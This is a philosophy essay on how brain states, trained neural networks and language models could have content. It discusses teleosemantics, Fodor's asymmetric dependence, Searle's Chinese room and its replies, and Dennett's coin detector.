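The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a similar difficulty with words. In *A Theory of Reference*, one of his Gifford Lectures, he points out that both soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". On Fodor's theory, the word refers to real soldiers only if they would still cause people to say it in a situation where pretenders didn't. But as long as "soldier" keeps its meaning, a man who says he is a soldier will get other people to use the word. If pretenders stopped having this effect, the most likely explanation would be that the word had changed its meaning, and then real soldiers wouldn't prompt it either, so the dependence would run in both directions. Fodor could suppose instead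 that people had learned to spot every impostor, but Putnam thinks this situation is too far from the actual one to count. Nor can Fodor consider only situations in which the word keeps its meaning, because meaning is what he set out to explain.

Some words refer to things that have never caused anyone to use them. Putnam imagines half a dozen people who each secretly own more than a hundred billion dollars. The word "superbillionaire" refers to them even if none of them has ever caused anyone to say it.

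Putnam also objects to Fodor's use of "cause". When a pressure cooker explodes, we say the stuck valve caused it, not the lack of holes elsewhere in the pot, although the explosion needed both. If every contributing factor counted as a cause, the frog's optic nerve would count too. Flies and pellets couldn't cause the state without the nerve, and the nerve would still contribute to it if there were no flies or pellets, so the state would mean "optic nerve". (Putnam's own example is the past behaviour of English speakers, without which nobody would say "cat".) Fodor therefore has to use "cause" in its everyday sense, in which we pick out one factor according to our interests, but being interested in something already involves thinking about it.

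This last objection is weaker than the one about soldiers, because experiments can show which factors contribute to an effect regardless of anyone's interests. However, Fodor needs to know which of those factors the state is about.

### Food or dark dots?

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and David Papineau explain content by biological function, an approach called teleosemantics. On their account, a trait's function is what earlier traits of the same kind did that caused them to be selected. A damaged heart has the function of pumping even when it can't pump. Similarly, a state can be in error because it can fail to correspond to what it should. But the three disagree about which part of the frog determines what the state should correspond to.

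Millikan thinks of a representation as a message between a producer and a consumer. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and beavers nearby dive for cover. Diving saved their ancestors when a splash coincided with danger and wasted energy when it didn't, so the splash means there is danger here and now. In the frog, the producer is the visual system, and the consumer is the machinery that launches the tongue, whose function is to get food into the frog. To find out what the visual system's state represents, we look at the past occasions when the consumer succeeded and ask what the state had to correspond to for that success to make sense. It had to correspond to food, so the frog is mistaken about the pellet.

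In Millikan's theory, the correspondence between a state and what it represents needs only to have held often enough to benefit the consumer, the system that uses the state. Her theory therefore doesn't require certainty, as Dretske's does. The light that reaches a frog's eye doesn't feed the frog, so her theory also explains why the frog's state isn't about that light.

Neander focuses on the system that produces the state, and argues that it can have a *response function*, a function to do something because something else has caused it to. The frog's visual system has the function of going into a certain state in response to small, dark, moving things. It can't have the function of responding to nutritional value, because no frog's visual system has been sensitive to nutritional value, so there can't have been selection for that sensitivity. The state therefore means "something small, dark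 and moving", and the frog is right about the pellet. The frog is wrong only if the state is set off by something that isn't small, dark and moving, as when a frog with brain damage tries to catch a hand.

The frog's eye also responds to light, so Neander needs a further condition to exclude light as what the state is about. The visual system responds to the small dark thing *by* responding to the light it reflects, and not the other way round, so the state is about the thing.

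Millikan's and Neander's theories assign different meanings to the same brain state in an example from Pietroski (1992), as retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Imaginary animals called kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoyed being in this state, so every morning they climbed the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunted in the valley at dawn, and the kimu on the hills survived. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf here" rather than "red", although a kimu that met a snorf might not recognise it. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run towards it. Pietroski thinks it absurd to say that the kimu are thinking about the absence of snorf. He takes the state to represent red, as it does on Neander's theory.

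Millikan accepts the consequence. She distinguishes the property that a state represents from the properties that cause it, and asks how a tortoise could otherwise represent food, since nobody can see that something is nutritious. The question is fair, but her point is more convincing for the tortoise than for the kimu. Tortoises eat the food they find, whereas what a kimu does with its brain state is connected to snorfs only by the lucky location of the hill.

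Another objection is that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. Snapping at a fly helped ancestral frogs only when the fly was healthy and no crow was nearby to eat them, so perhaps the frog's state means "healthy food and no crow". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing that message only if it received signals carrying this information, and it doesn't. But then what the visual system is sensitive to limits the content after all, and this limit might seem to exclude nutrition too. She can answer that light from small dark things does carry some information about food, because most such things near a pond are food.

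Neander claims that the contents her theory assigns suit the science of vision, in which the brain first works out an object's visible features and only later what sort of object it is. Her theory can also separate properties that have always gone together. Something is *grue* if it is green and observed before some future date, say 2040, or else is blue. Every green thing observed so far has been grue. Neander says that our visual system responds to green, because a system that responded to grue would have to change its response in 2040, and ours has no mechanism for tracking the date. For much the same reason, a mechanism with no check for numbers above 57 adds instead of quadding.

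Manolo Martinez, in a review of Neander's book *A Mark of the Mental*, points out that this kind of precision comes from causes. Neander requires that the system respond to things *in virtue of* their being small and dark, so a content can be only as definite as the causal facts. Martinez thinks these facts are rather indefinite. The scientists who first described the frog's detector in 1959 said that it detects bugs, and in some contexts that seems a good description of what causes it to fire. Martinez also doubts that the state's power to discriminate can make it stand for the object rather than the light. Bugs affect the frog's neurons only through patterns of light, so by a theorem of information theory, the neurons carry at least as much information about those patterns as about bugs.

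The theorem counts against any attempt to determine a state's content from how much information it carries. It seems a weaker objection to Neander's condition about means, which concerns what the visual system does by doing something else.

Papineau began with desires. He held that a desire is for the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and that a belief is true in the circumstances that guarantee that acting on it will satisfy the desire. If hunger and a belief send me to the fridge, and I will get food only if there is food in the fridge, then the belief is that there is food in the fridge. Frogs may have no beliefs or desires, and Papineau used to hold that what their states represent is indeterminate. His *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies a more general rule to monkeys' alarm calls, on which a call is true in the circumstances in which its hearers' behaviour would be appropriate.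 The same rule probably gives the frog's state the content "food", as Millikan's does.

His account of beliefs has trouble with the word "guarantee". Whether my trip to the fridge succeeds also depends on my beliefs about where the kitchen is, and on gravity and oxygen, about which I may have no beliefs. Papineau deals with the dependence on other beliefs by comparing different sets of beliefs that lead to successful action. The dependence on conditions I have no beliefs about remains a problem, since no set of true beliefs guarantees that the kitchen floor will hold.

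Karl Bergman proposes that we accept the indeterminacy as real. There may be no fact about whether the frog's state means "food" or "small dark thing", just as there is no fact about exactly how many grains make a heap. He argues that this indeterminacy needn't spread to human beliefs. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan says that none of the theories based on information or function picks out contents as fine-grained as those we ordinarily attribute to minds.

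She may have in mind properties like triangular and trilateral, which coincide in every possible case. Most of these theories aren't designed to separate such properties, because they concern what a state refers to, not how the state presents it. Neander's comes closest, because a corner detector and an edge detector respond to different parts of a figure. But it wouldn't help distinguish "two" from "the only even prime".

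### From organs to tasks

Shea's theory belongs to the same family, but it puts more weight on what a system achieves. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, sets aside consciousness, beliefs and desires. He is interested in states such as those that keep someone upright while she steers round the other people on a pavement. His account looks for three features:

1. The system produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions.
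2. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome.
3. The mechanism has internal parts whose relations to the world the system can exploit in producing the outcome.

A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature drops fails the robustness requirement, but it would barely meet it if it also closed them when the light faded. The quarry's light sensor seems to fail, since only one kind of input opens its gate. The sensor responds to a specific property, but on this account that doesn't make any part of it a representation.

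Often the exploitable relation is a correlation, like the one between the frog's state and food. It can also be a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain finds the shortest route to a goal by running activity through this network while the animal stands still. The plan works because the connections between the cells match the layout of the places.

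On Shea's theory, a correlation determines content only if it directly explains the system's success. The frog's state correlates with small dark things, but this helps to explain how the frog feeds itself only because such things are usually food. The state's correlation with food explains the feeding directly, so Shea's conditions seem to favour "food". He doesn't require the system to divide neatly into a producer and a consumer, which makes his theory easier to apply to a neural network, where the same units may do both jobs.

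The theory may also share some of Millikan's problems, including contents that are too specific. Egan raises a more basic objection, to which Shea has replied. She argues that his account covertly relies on the purposes of whoever is giving the explanation, and that content explains nothing in it. If the correlations and the history of selection already explain why the frog eats well, we can ask what we add by saying that its state *means* food. One answer is that we add a standard for mistakes, but the history already supplies one.

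### A stone painted red

Suppose the quarry's owners want iron, and the red stones there are rich in it. A laboratory tests 1,000 stones for iron and labels them "accept" or "reject". As before, the accepted stones are all red and round, and the others are all green and square. Engineers train a network on photographs of the stones until its outputs match the labels. The trained network has an internal state, K, that becomes active when the image is reddish and makes the gate open. Then someone paints a worthless green stone red, and the gate opens for it.

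The theories disagree about whether K is mistaken when the network responds to the painted stone. On Neander's theory K is correct, because training shaped the network to go into K in response to red things, and the stone is red. On Millikan's theory K is mistaken, because the network's verdicts succeeded when K corresponded to iron, so K means "rich in iron". Shea's conditions seem to give the same result as Millikan's. Fodor's theory favours "red", because iron-rich stones cause K only by looking red, and would not cause it if they were grey. By Dretske's 1986 standard, K has no definite content until the network can learn new signs of iron.

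None of these theories gives K the content "round", although every accepted stone in the training set was round. Roundness had no part in causing K or in making the verdicts succeed, and no law connects it with K.

So if Millikan is right, a network can select by one property while its state represents another. The quarry's network selects by redness, but its state would represent iron. When someone asks for "the criterion", the answer is redness if they want to know what the gate will do next, but it might be iron if they want to know what would count as a mistake.

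The engineers could also say that K's function may be to track stones that the laboratory would pass, since the training procedure had no access to the iron and only reduced the mismatch between the verdicts and the labels. If the laboratory's test also reacted to some worthless mineral, a stone full of it would get an "accept" label, and K would be right about the stone on this reading but wrong if its function is to track iron. This is the disjunction problem again, with "iron, or whatever the laboratory takes for iron" in place of "fly or pellet". Millikan's method suggests asking why the quarry kept the network. If the owners kept it because it brought them iron, then iron helps explain its success in a way that the laboratory's errors do not.

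All this makes content depend on history, which leads to the best-known objection to teleosemantics. Donald Davidson imagined that a collision of particles in a swamp happens to produce an exact replica of him. Swampman talks and acts just as Davidson would, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so according to most versions of teleosemantics he has no thoughts about anything. Many people find that hard to believe. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman don't reveal the nature of thought, just as people's intuitions in 1700 didn't reveal that water is H₂O.

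The objection is less fanciful when applied to networks. Engineers might train a second network on labels from a man who simply likes red stones, and it could end up with the same connections as the first. Millikan's theory implies that K means "rich in iron" in one network and "red", or "pleasing to this man", in the other, while Neander's implies that it means "red" in both. If Millikan is right, researchers could never find the difference by experimenting on the two networks alone. They would also have to know how each was trained.

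### Can text connect a state to the world?

The quarry's network at least has a camera. A language model that has only ever received text seems to have less to connect its states to stones. It is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. The activity of its units is recorded in vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Its states clearly carry information about words, but it is an open question whether any of them could be about stones.

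Two thought experiments suggest that they couldn't. Stevan Harnad imagined a system that knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up one string of shapes leads it only to other strings, never to the things they stand for. In Bender and Koller's version, which Williams describes, a very clever octopus taps the telegraph cable between two people on separate desert islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has never seen a coconut and cannot connect the signal with one.

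Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the states of a model trained on text can be about the world. They argue that these states can meet two conditions taken from theories like those of Dretske, Millikan and Shea: the state carries information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training has selected it because it carries that information. They don't claim that such models understand language or have minds.

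Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. The link is indirect, but so are most people's links to quarks and ancient cities, which they know from books and instruments. Williams sees a considerable hurdle here, because people constantly write about things that are absent, long past, merely possible or fictional, which makes the word "coconut" a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. That is true, but it is mainly a problem for the claim that a state means "there is a coconut here". A state might instead carry the information that coconuts grow on palms, whether or not the writer was near a coconut.

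Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mostly on fine-tuning for the condition about selection. Fine-tuning is further training that pushes a model towards answers that people judge helpful, harmless and accurate. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is, so on their view, if training keeps a state because it helps the model give true answers, that state has the function of tracking the facts. In a later post about the paper, they suggest more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough alone. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may form states that track the positions of the pieces, because those positions determine which moves are legal.

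They conclude that a model's states can be about the world even if it has no cameras or body, and that having them doesn't guarantee this. A model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels if its training never rewarded anything more.

The argument from fine-tuning depends on what the training rewarded. Suppose people train a language model to accept true statements and reject false ones. If they check each statement against the facts, the model's states may acquire the function of tracking truth. But if they approve whatever sounds right to them, then wherever plausibility and truth differ, a state that tracks what people find plausible will do better than one that tracks truth. As with the quarry's laboratory, the model's makers may intend one criterion and reinforce another. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a model's contents may not match human concepts, because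 its training and what counts as success for it are so unlike ours. A model trained to pick out true statements might sort statements by a property we have no word for.

### Similar words and similar colours

Others have looked for a connection with the world in how a model's states are arranged, and Williams reviews several of their findings. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' activity for colour words with a standard scheme that gives each colour three coordinates. Words for similar colours, such as violet and purple, tended to produce similar activity. The match was modest but better than chance. Gurnee and Tegmark found that activity in some models varied along a direction corresponding to time, so a prompt about an event produced a value between those for earlier and later events.

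A structural match like this shows very little by itself, because with enough states and some freedom in pairing them with things, one can find a match with almost anything. The match might also be a by-product of a match with something else. For example, people use the words "violet" and "purple" in similar sentences, partly because the colours look alike, so a model that captured only the similarities between the sentences would still end up with states that roughly match the colours.

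Williams therefore adds the condition that the system has to *exploit* the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. Imagine a model that correctly says which of two battles came first. If it gets the answer by comparing their positions along its direction for time, the match between those positions and the dates explains why it is right. The match would still exist if the model instead recalled a sentence about the two battles, but it wouldn't explain the correct answer. Language models also face a difficulty that the rat doesn't. Finding a burrow is plainly a task in the world, but producing the next word seems to involve only text. Williams thinks it is a serious possibility that some models meet the condition anyway, though evidence has yet to settle the question.

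So when a network is trained to select by a criterion, finding an internal arrangement that mirrors the criterion doesn't show that the network uses that arrangement. A network might order stones by iron content along some internal direction and still open the gate because of a different state that responds to red. The arrangement would then be irrelevant to its verdicts, as the roots of Granny's zinnias were to her choices.

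Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, doubts that language models use meanings at all. She proposes the Functioning Criterion, under which a system understands only if the meanings of its states help to causally explain how it works and what it does. She then compares two explanations of why a model's output makes sense: the model is sensitive to what words mean, or it is sensitive only to how often and where they occur. Titus thinks the second is better. Since people put words where they do because of what the words mean, a model that captured only the placement would still produce sensible text. In her view, the models reflect the meaning that people have put into the text, without functioning to represent it.

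Her simplest example is Word2Vec, an early program that gave each word a vector by learning to predict its neighbours. "The policeman found the suspect" and "The man found the suspect" are both normal sentences, so "policeman" and "man" get similar vectors. This similarity primarily reflects where the words appear in text. She makes the same case against larger models because they too learned by predicting text, and she doesn't think ChatGPT's fine-tuning changed its workings enough to matter.

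But what a procedure rewards doesn't settle how the trained system works. Natural selection rewards survival, and it produced eyes that respond to small dark things. In the same way, training that rewards only good predictions about a board game might produce states that track the pieces. Titus considers this reply and regards it as the most interesting one. She accepts that researchers could find such states by studying how a network's parts affect its output, and thinks the approach promising. Her objection is that the study she examined, of a language model called BERT, gave no strong evidence of them. That is a verdict on the evidence available in 2023, and better evidence could overturn it. (Searle's rejection of these theories is more sweeping, since he denies that any such causal facts could give a machine's states meaning of their own.)

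Her contrast also gives a test for a model that selects by a criterion. Suppose a company trains a language model to pick out customers' complaints, and nearly all the complaints in its records contain the word "refund". A state that is active for complaints will also be active for "refund", so the model's success fits either criterion. A customer who writes "The heater caught fire, and I don't even want my money back" has complained without using the word. If the model misses her message, the word explains its earlier selections better than their being complaints does. If the model selects her message, "refund" was not its whole criterion, although some other pattern of words might still be.

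## Can a machine have criteria of its own?

A company that trains a model to find complaints takes each "yes" to mean that a customer has complained. Searle (1980) held in *Minds, brains, and programs* that a computer's output means something only to the people who program it and the people who use it. If he is right, the company has a criterion and the model doesn't. Pointing out what causes the model's states would not answer Searle, because he denied that causal links between symbols and things could give a program any understanding.

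### A man with a rulebook

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate the hamburger, the answer is presumably no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give such answers because it contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI claimed that a program like this literally understands the story.

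Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined that he was locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He follows the rules to match Chinese marks by shape alone and hand out other marks in response. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, and to the people outside they look as good as the answers he gives to questions about English stories. Yet he understands only the English stories. With the Chinese ones, he does everything a computer would do if it ran the rulebook as a program, so Searle concluded that the computer wouldn't understand the stories either.

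The same room could be used to sort stones. Suppose each slip describes a stone in Chinese, and the man hands back one mark if the slip contains the character for "red" and a different mark if it doesn't. A foreman outside reads the two marks as "accept" and "reject". The man has a criterion in mind, but it concerns the shape of a character, and he could apply it for years without learning that the slips describe stones.

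Searle later set out the argument in three premises. SIUE's *Searle*, a page of university course notes, gives them roughly like this:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols, which the rules identify by shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.

It follows that running a program is not enough by itself to have a mind. Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The notes defend it by pointing out that one formal system allows infinitely many interpretations. For example, the rules for the stones would work just as well if the people outside used the marks to talk about horses.

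Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often suppose. He denied that anything could understand just because it runs the right program. But he thought that machines can think, because brains are machines. He also allowed that something made of other materials might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he regarded this as an empirical question.

### Does the whole room understand?

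According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the system he is part of does. That system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system couldn't understand it either, because it is just a part of him.

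This last step doesn't follow, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. Someone's immune system distinguishes a virus from their own cells, but they couldn't tell the two apart if they were shown both. If the memorised program did understand Chinese, the man might have no way of knowing.

Searle also considers the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that they are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes how the Chinese subsystem seems to the man, and Searle's opponents deny that the man is the one to ask. Robert Wilensky, one of the first commentators on the paper, suggested asking the room, in Chinese, whether it understood Chinese.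 It would answer that of course it did. Searle thought this added nothing, since the marks in that answer would mean no more to the man than any others.

Searle's better objection is that his opponents credit the system with understanding only because it gives the right answers. If taking something in, processing it according to a program and producing an output were enough for understanding, a stomach would understand too, because at some level of description it also processes information. Defenders of the systems reply can say that a stomach does nothing as complicated as discussing a story, but they then need to explain what kind of complexity matters, and why.

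### Connecting the room to the world

According to the robot reply, the program lacks understanding because it is cut off from what its symbols stand for. If a computer controlled a robot that had a television camera and arms and could walk about, hammer nails and eat, the robot would understand what it was doing.

Searle points out that this already concedes that understanding depends on more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He follows the same rules as before and understands no more than he did.

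Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program isn't enough for understanding. But in his 1980 reply, *Searle on what only brains can do*, he argued that the right causal links between a system's symbols and the world might supply what is missing. In his view, Searle had shown only that one kind of link, in which a man sits between the symbols and the world, is the wrong kind. Fodor also thought an organism's connections to the world were more likely to matter than its biochemistry.

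Searle replied that the same thought experiment works for any link. Suppose egg foo yung causes the symbol for egg foo yung to appear, in whatever way Fodor likes. The man in the room still can't tell what the symbol means unless he is aware of the connection, and then the explanation relies on his awareness, which already has intentionality. Fodor couldn't say in 1980 which links were the right ones. He tried to seven years later, with his theory of asymmetric dependence.

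Searle seems to ask too much here. No neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain knows what egg foo yung is, but nobody concludes that she can't understand the words. If every symbol needed an interpreter inside the system, we would face the same endless regress as with the foreman's cards. Searle himself thinks that a brain produces states that have meaning without an interpreter. But Fodor could say the same about a robot with the right connections, and the man's inability to interpret the symbols wouldn't refute him.

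Searle can still ask why causal connections should amount to meaning when the robot isn't aware of anything. That is a serious question, but it is about awareness, whereas the first version of his argument was supposed to rely only on the difference between syntax and semantics.

### Simulated neurons

The brain simulator reply changes the program instead. Suppose the program reproduces each neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. If the program doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see how she does.

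Searle imagines a man who operates a huge arrangement of water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When he receives Chinese symbols, he looks up which valves to turn, and the answer comes out at the other end. Neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. The pipes copy the pattern of firings but not the neurons' ability to produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

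Searle's comparison of simulated understanding to a simulated rainstorm, which isn't wet, assumes what he needs to prove. A simulated calculation is still a calculation, and those who think that understanding depends on how a system is organised expect simulated understanding to be real in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies this view, functionalism, as the broader target of Searle's argument. Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, so for them it doesn't matter whether neurons or transistors fill those roles.

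John Haugeland challenged the comparison with another example. A film coats a woman's neurons so that they can no longer trigger each other, and a fast-moving demon stimulates each neuron exactly when its neighbours would have. Searle accepted that she would still understand Chinese, because her neurons kept their causal powers and only needed some help. So he doesn't object to an outside agent passing on the signals, even though the man with the valves does something similar. The difference must lie in what a neuron does besides passing on signals, and Searle admitted that he didn't know how the brain produces mental states.

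He also considered a robot that combines all three replies, with a simulated brain in its head and behaviour just like ours. He agreed that we would naturally believe it had a mind. But he thought that if we learned a formal program accounted for everything it did, we would give up that belief and see the robot as an ingenious dummy.

### Real thirst and thirsty lawns

People say that a photoelectric door "knows" when to open. Searle thinks we talk this way because we build tools for our own purposes and then describe them as if the purposes were theirs. In his replies to the 1980 commentators, he distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which belongs to actual mental states, from the intentionality that observers ascribe to other things. *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (Searle, 1992) divides the ascriptions in two, which gives three cases:

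- A woman who has had nothing to drink all day is thirsty. Her desire is about water whatever anyone else thinks, so its intentionality is intrinsic.
- A French sentence means that somebody is thirsty. It really does have this meaning, but only because French speakers use it that way. Its intentionality is derived.
- A gardener says that his lawn is thirsty. The lawn needs water but doesn't want any, so its intentionality is only as-if.

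In the quarry, the owner's wish for red stones has intrinsic intentionality, and the words on the foreman's card have derived intentionality. A worker who says the gate "wants" red stones is giving an as-if description. In *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*, Moisl uses the more common word "original" for Searle's "intrinsic", and illustrates the contrast with a thermostat, which people describe as wanting to keep the temperature even.

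Derived and as-if intentionality are easy to confuse in a computer. The word "accept" on a screen has derived intentionality, because it has a meaning in English and the engineers have given it a use in the quarry. The machine can display this word without meaning anything by it. If someone says that the network decided to accept the stone, Searle would call that as-if intentionality.

Searle thought that functions depend on observers too, which would undermine theories like Millikan's. On his view, it is a fact about nature that hearts pump blood, and perhaps that they became common because they do, but the claim that hearts are for pumping also depends on our interest in survival. Millikan can reply that she defines functions by history alone, so hearts can have a function even if nobody values survival. They probably disagree most about whether a function of this kind is enough for real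 error, as opposed to an outcome we dislike.

The gate still opens because of redness, whether or not anyone ascribes anything to it. So if a machine's criterion is just the property that determines what it accepts, the machine has one even on Searle's view, since he denies only that the machine has the criterion in mind.

### One circuit, two computations

In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that the computer is at least handling symbols. He withdrew that assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), arguing that physics contains voltages and molecules but no symbols, and that a physical process counts as a computation only because someone treats it as one.

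A simple circuit shows what he had in mind. It has two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage, and the output is high only if both inputs are. To say what it computes, we need to decide which voltage stands for 1.

| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
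| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

On the first reading, the circuit computes "and". On the second, it computes "or". The physics is the same in both cases.

Searle also made the much stronger claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the structure of the program. The obvious reply is that if someone had typed a different letter, WordStar would have shown a different letter, and there is no reason to think that the molecules in the wall would have moved in a matching way. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation, with conditions about causes and counterfactuals, might exclude the wall. But he thought the deeper problem would remain, because being a symbol still wouldn't be a physical property.

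This is right about the labels, since nothing in the circuit makes a high voltage a 1, just as nothing in Sober's toy makes the bottom of the tube the place for successful balls. But no choice of 1 and 0, used consistently for all three wires, makes this circuit's output independent of its first input. An engineer can therefore find out which differences in the input affect the output, whatever she calls them. That is enough to establish what a sorter selects by, but not what its verdicts mean.

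### Wanting water without wanting H₂O

Searle's most direct argument about intensionality is in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. A man who knows no chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, although water is H₂O. Searle says the desire has an *aspectual shape*, meaning it presents its object under one aspect and not another. On the usual view, water is H₂O in every possible situation, so the difference between wanting water and wanting H₂O is hyperintensional, like that between triangular and trilateral. A complete list of what would satisfy the man's desire wouldn't show whether he wanted water or H₂O.

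Searle used aspectual shape to argue that there can be no intrinsic intentionality without a link to consciousness. The main steps are these:

1. Every state with intrinsic intentionality has an aspectual shape.
2. Third-person facts, whether about behaviour or about the brain, never suffice to give a state one aspectual shape and not another.
3. While a belief or desire is unconscious, the only facts about it are third-person facts about the brain.
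4. So an unconscious state can have an aspectual shape only because it could cause conscious thoughts that have it.

He concluded that every unconscious intentional state is accessible in principle to consciousness, and he called this the connection principle. By this principle, a machine that couldn't be conscious couldn't want water *as water* or look for red stones *as red*.

The first step is plausible for beliefs and desires. A man can't want water without thinking of it in some way, if only as the stuff in that glass. It is less clear for the frog's state. Millikan holds that the state represents food, but not that the frog thinks of it as food. Searle could answer that if the state has no aspectual shape, its intentionality is only as-if. But then the first step partly determines what he counts as intentionality.

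The second step is the important one. The man will walk to the tap whether he wants water or H₂O, but if someone offers him two bottles, labelled "water" and "H₂O", he will probably choose the first. Searle replies that this choice is only evidence, because it shows what the man wants only if he means the same by these words as we do. Quine had argued that a speaker's behaviour can't settle what his words refer to, and concluded that there is no fact about this beyond the behaviour. Searle thought this conclusion refuted Quine's assumption that only behaviour counts, since Searle knew what he meant by his own words.

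Searle says that a perfect brain scanner wouldn't help either, because to identify the man's desire from the scan we would already need to know which brain patterns go with which desires. That is a good point about how we find out what someone desires, but it doesn't show that the desire is anything more than the pattern. A chemist also has to learn that water is H₂O before she can recognise water from its formula, yet water is nothing more than H₂O.

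There is also a plausible candidate for the third-person difference. The man might have two internal symbols for the same stuff, one connected to taps and thirst and the other to a half-forgotten science lesson. Wanting water would then mean having a desire that contains the first symbol. Engineers could build the same arrangement into a machine, with one record for "triangular", which it uses to reason about angles, and another for "trilateral", which it uses to reason about sides. Until the machine proves the connection between them, it can conclude that a figure is triangular without concluding that it is trilateral. Damage to one record would also leave the other intact. These facts about the machine's organisation distinguish two criteria that no possible figure could separate.

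Searle would say that the machine only behaves *as if* it thought of the figure under one aspect, because the figure doesn't appear to it in any way. If he is right, the machine lacks experience, but its two records still differ.

Most people who think that minds depend on brains would accept the third step. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and at that moment her belief seems to consist only of the state of her brain.

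The fourth step fits badly with the second. If the sleeping woman's belief has its aspectual shape because her brain could produce certain conscious thoughts, then a fact about her brain does fix the shape, at least together with facts about what those thoughts would be like. Searle allows this because he thinks conscious thoughts have their shapes in a way that nothing else could. But it isn't obvious how being conscious fixes a thought's shape. When the man at the tap consciously wants water, he may notice a dry throat, an image of a full glass and the word "water". The dry throat and the image would be the same if he wanted H₂O. The word distinguishes the two desires only if it already has a definite meaning for him, and Kripke's sceptic argued that nothing a person has in mind fixes what he means by a word.

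Searle can insist that we simply know what we mean, and that this knowledge is more than a collection of feelings, images and words. Perhaps we do, but nobody has explained what the knowledge consists in, so it would be a strange basis for denying the same knowledge to a machine. Rey complained of "first-person meaning mysticism" in Fodor, and the complaint seems at least as fair against Searle.

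The connection principle also has a serious drawback. It implies that the rules linguists say we follow when we speak, and the early steps by which the brain works out the shape of what we see, are not mental, because nobody can become conscious of them. Searle accepted this. In his view there are only neurons, which behave as if they followed rules. Evans and Davies would agree that tacit knowledge of grammar is unlike ordinary belief, but they would still hold that causal facts show which of two equivalent grammars a speaker uses.

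The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject the connection between understanding and consciousness can hold that running a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. They can also hold that a robot might be conscious, perhaps at the level of a dog, without understanding any language.

### A coin detector goes to Panama

Dennett attacked the idea of intrinsic intentionality in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). His main example is a device in an American drinks machine that goes into a state, Q, when someone puts in a quarter. If a metal slug of the right size and weight also triggers Q, the device has made a mistake, because its makers designed it to detect quarters.

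Now suppose the machine goes to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is a coin of the same size, weight and metal. If a Panamanian owner installs it to accept quarter-balboas, then Q means that someone has put in a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter triggers it by mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett held that once we know how people designed, chose and used the machine, there is no further fact to discover, such as whether the meaning of Q changed on the ship, on the day of installation or after the first sale.

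Searle could accept all this, since a coin detector has only derived intentionality. But Dennett argued that the same is true of us. Suppose a man moves, without knowing it, to a planet where animals of a different species look exactly like horses. When he first sees one and thinks "horse", he seems to be mistaken. After he has spent thirty years feeding and riding these animals, it is less clear that he is still mistaken when he thinks "horse". Introspection won't tell him, because his thoughts would feel the same either way. Dennett concluded that there may be no deeper fact about what he means, just as there was none about Q.

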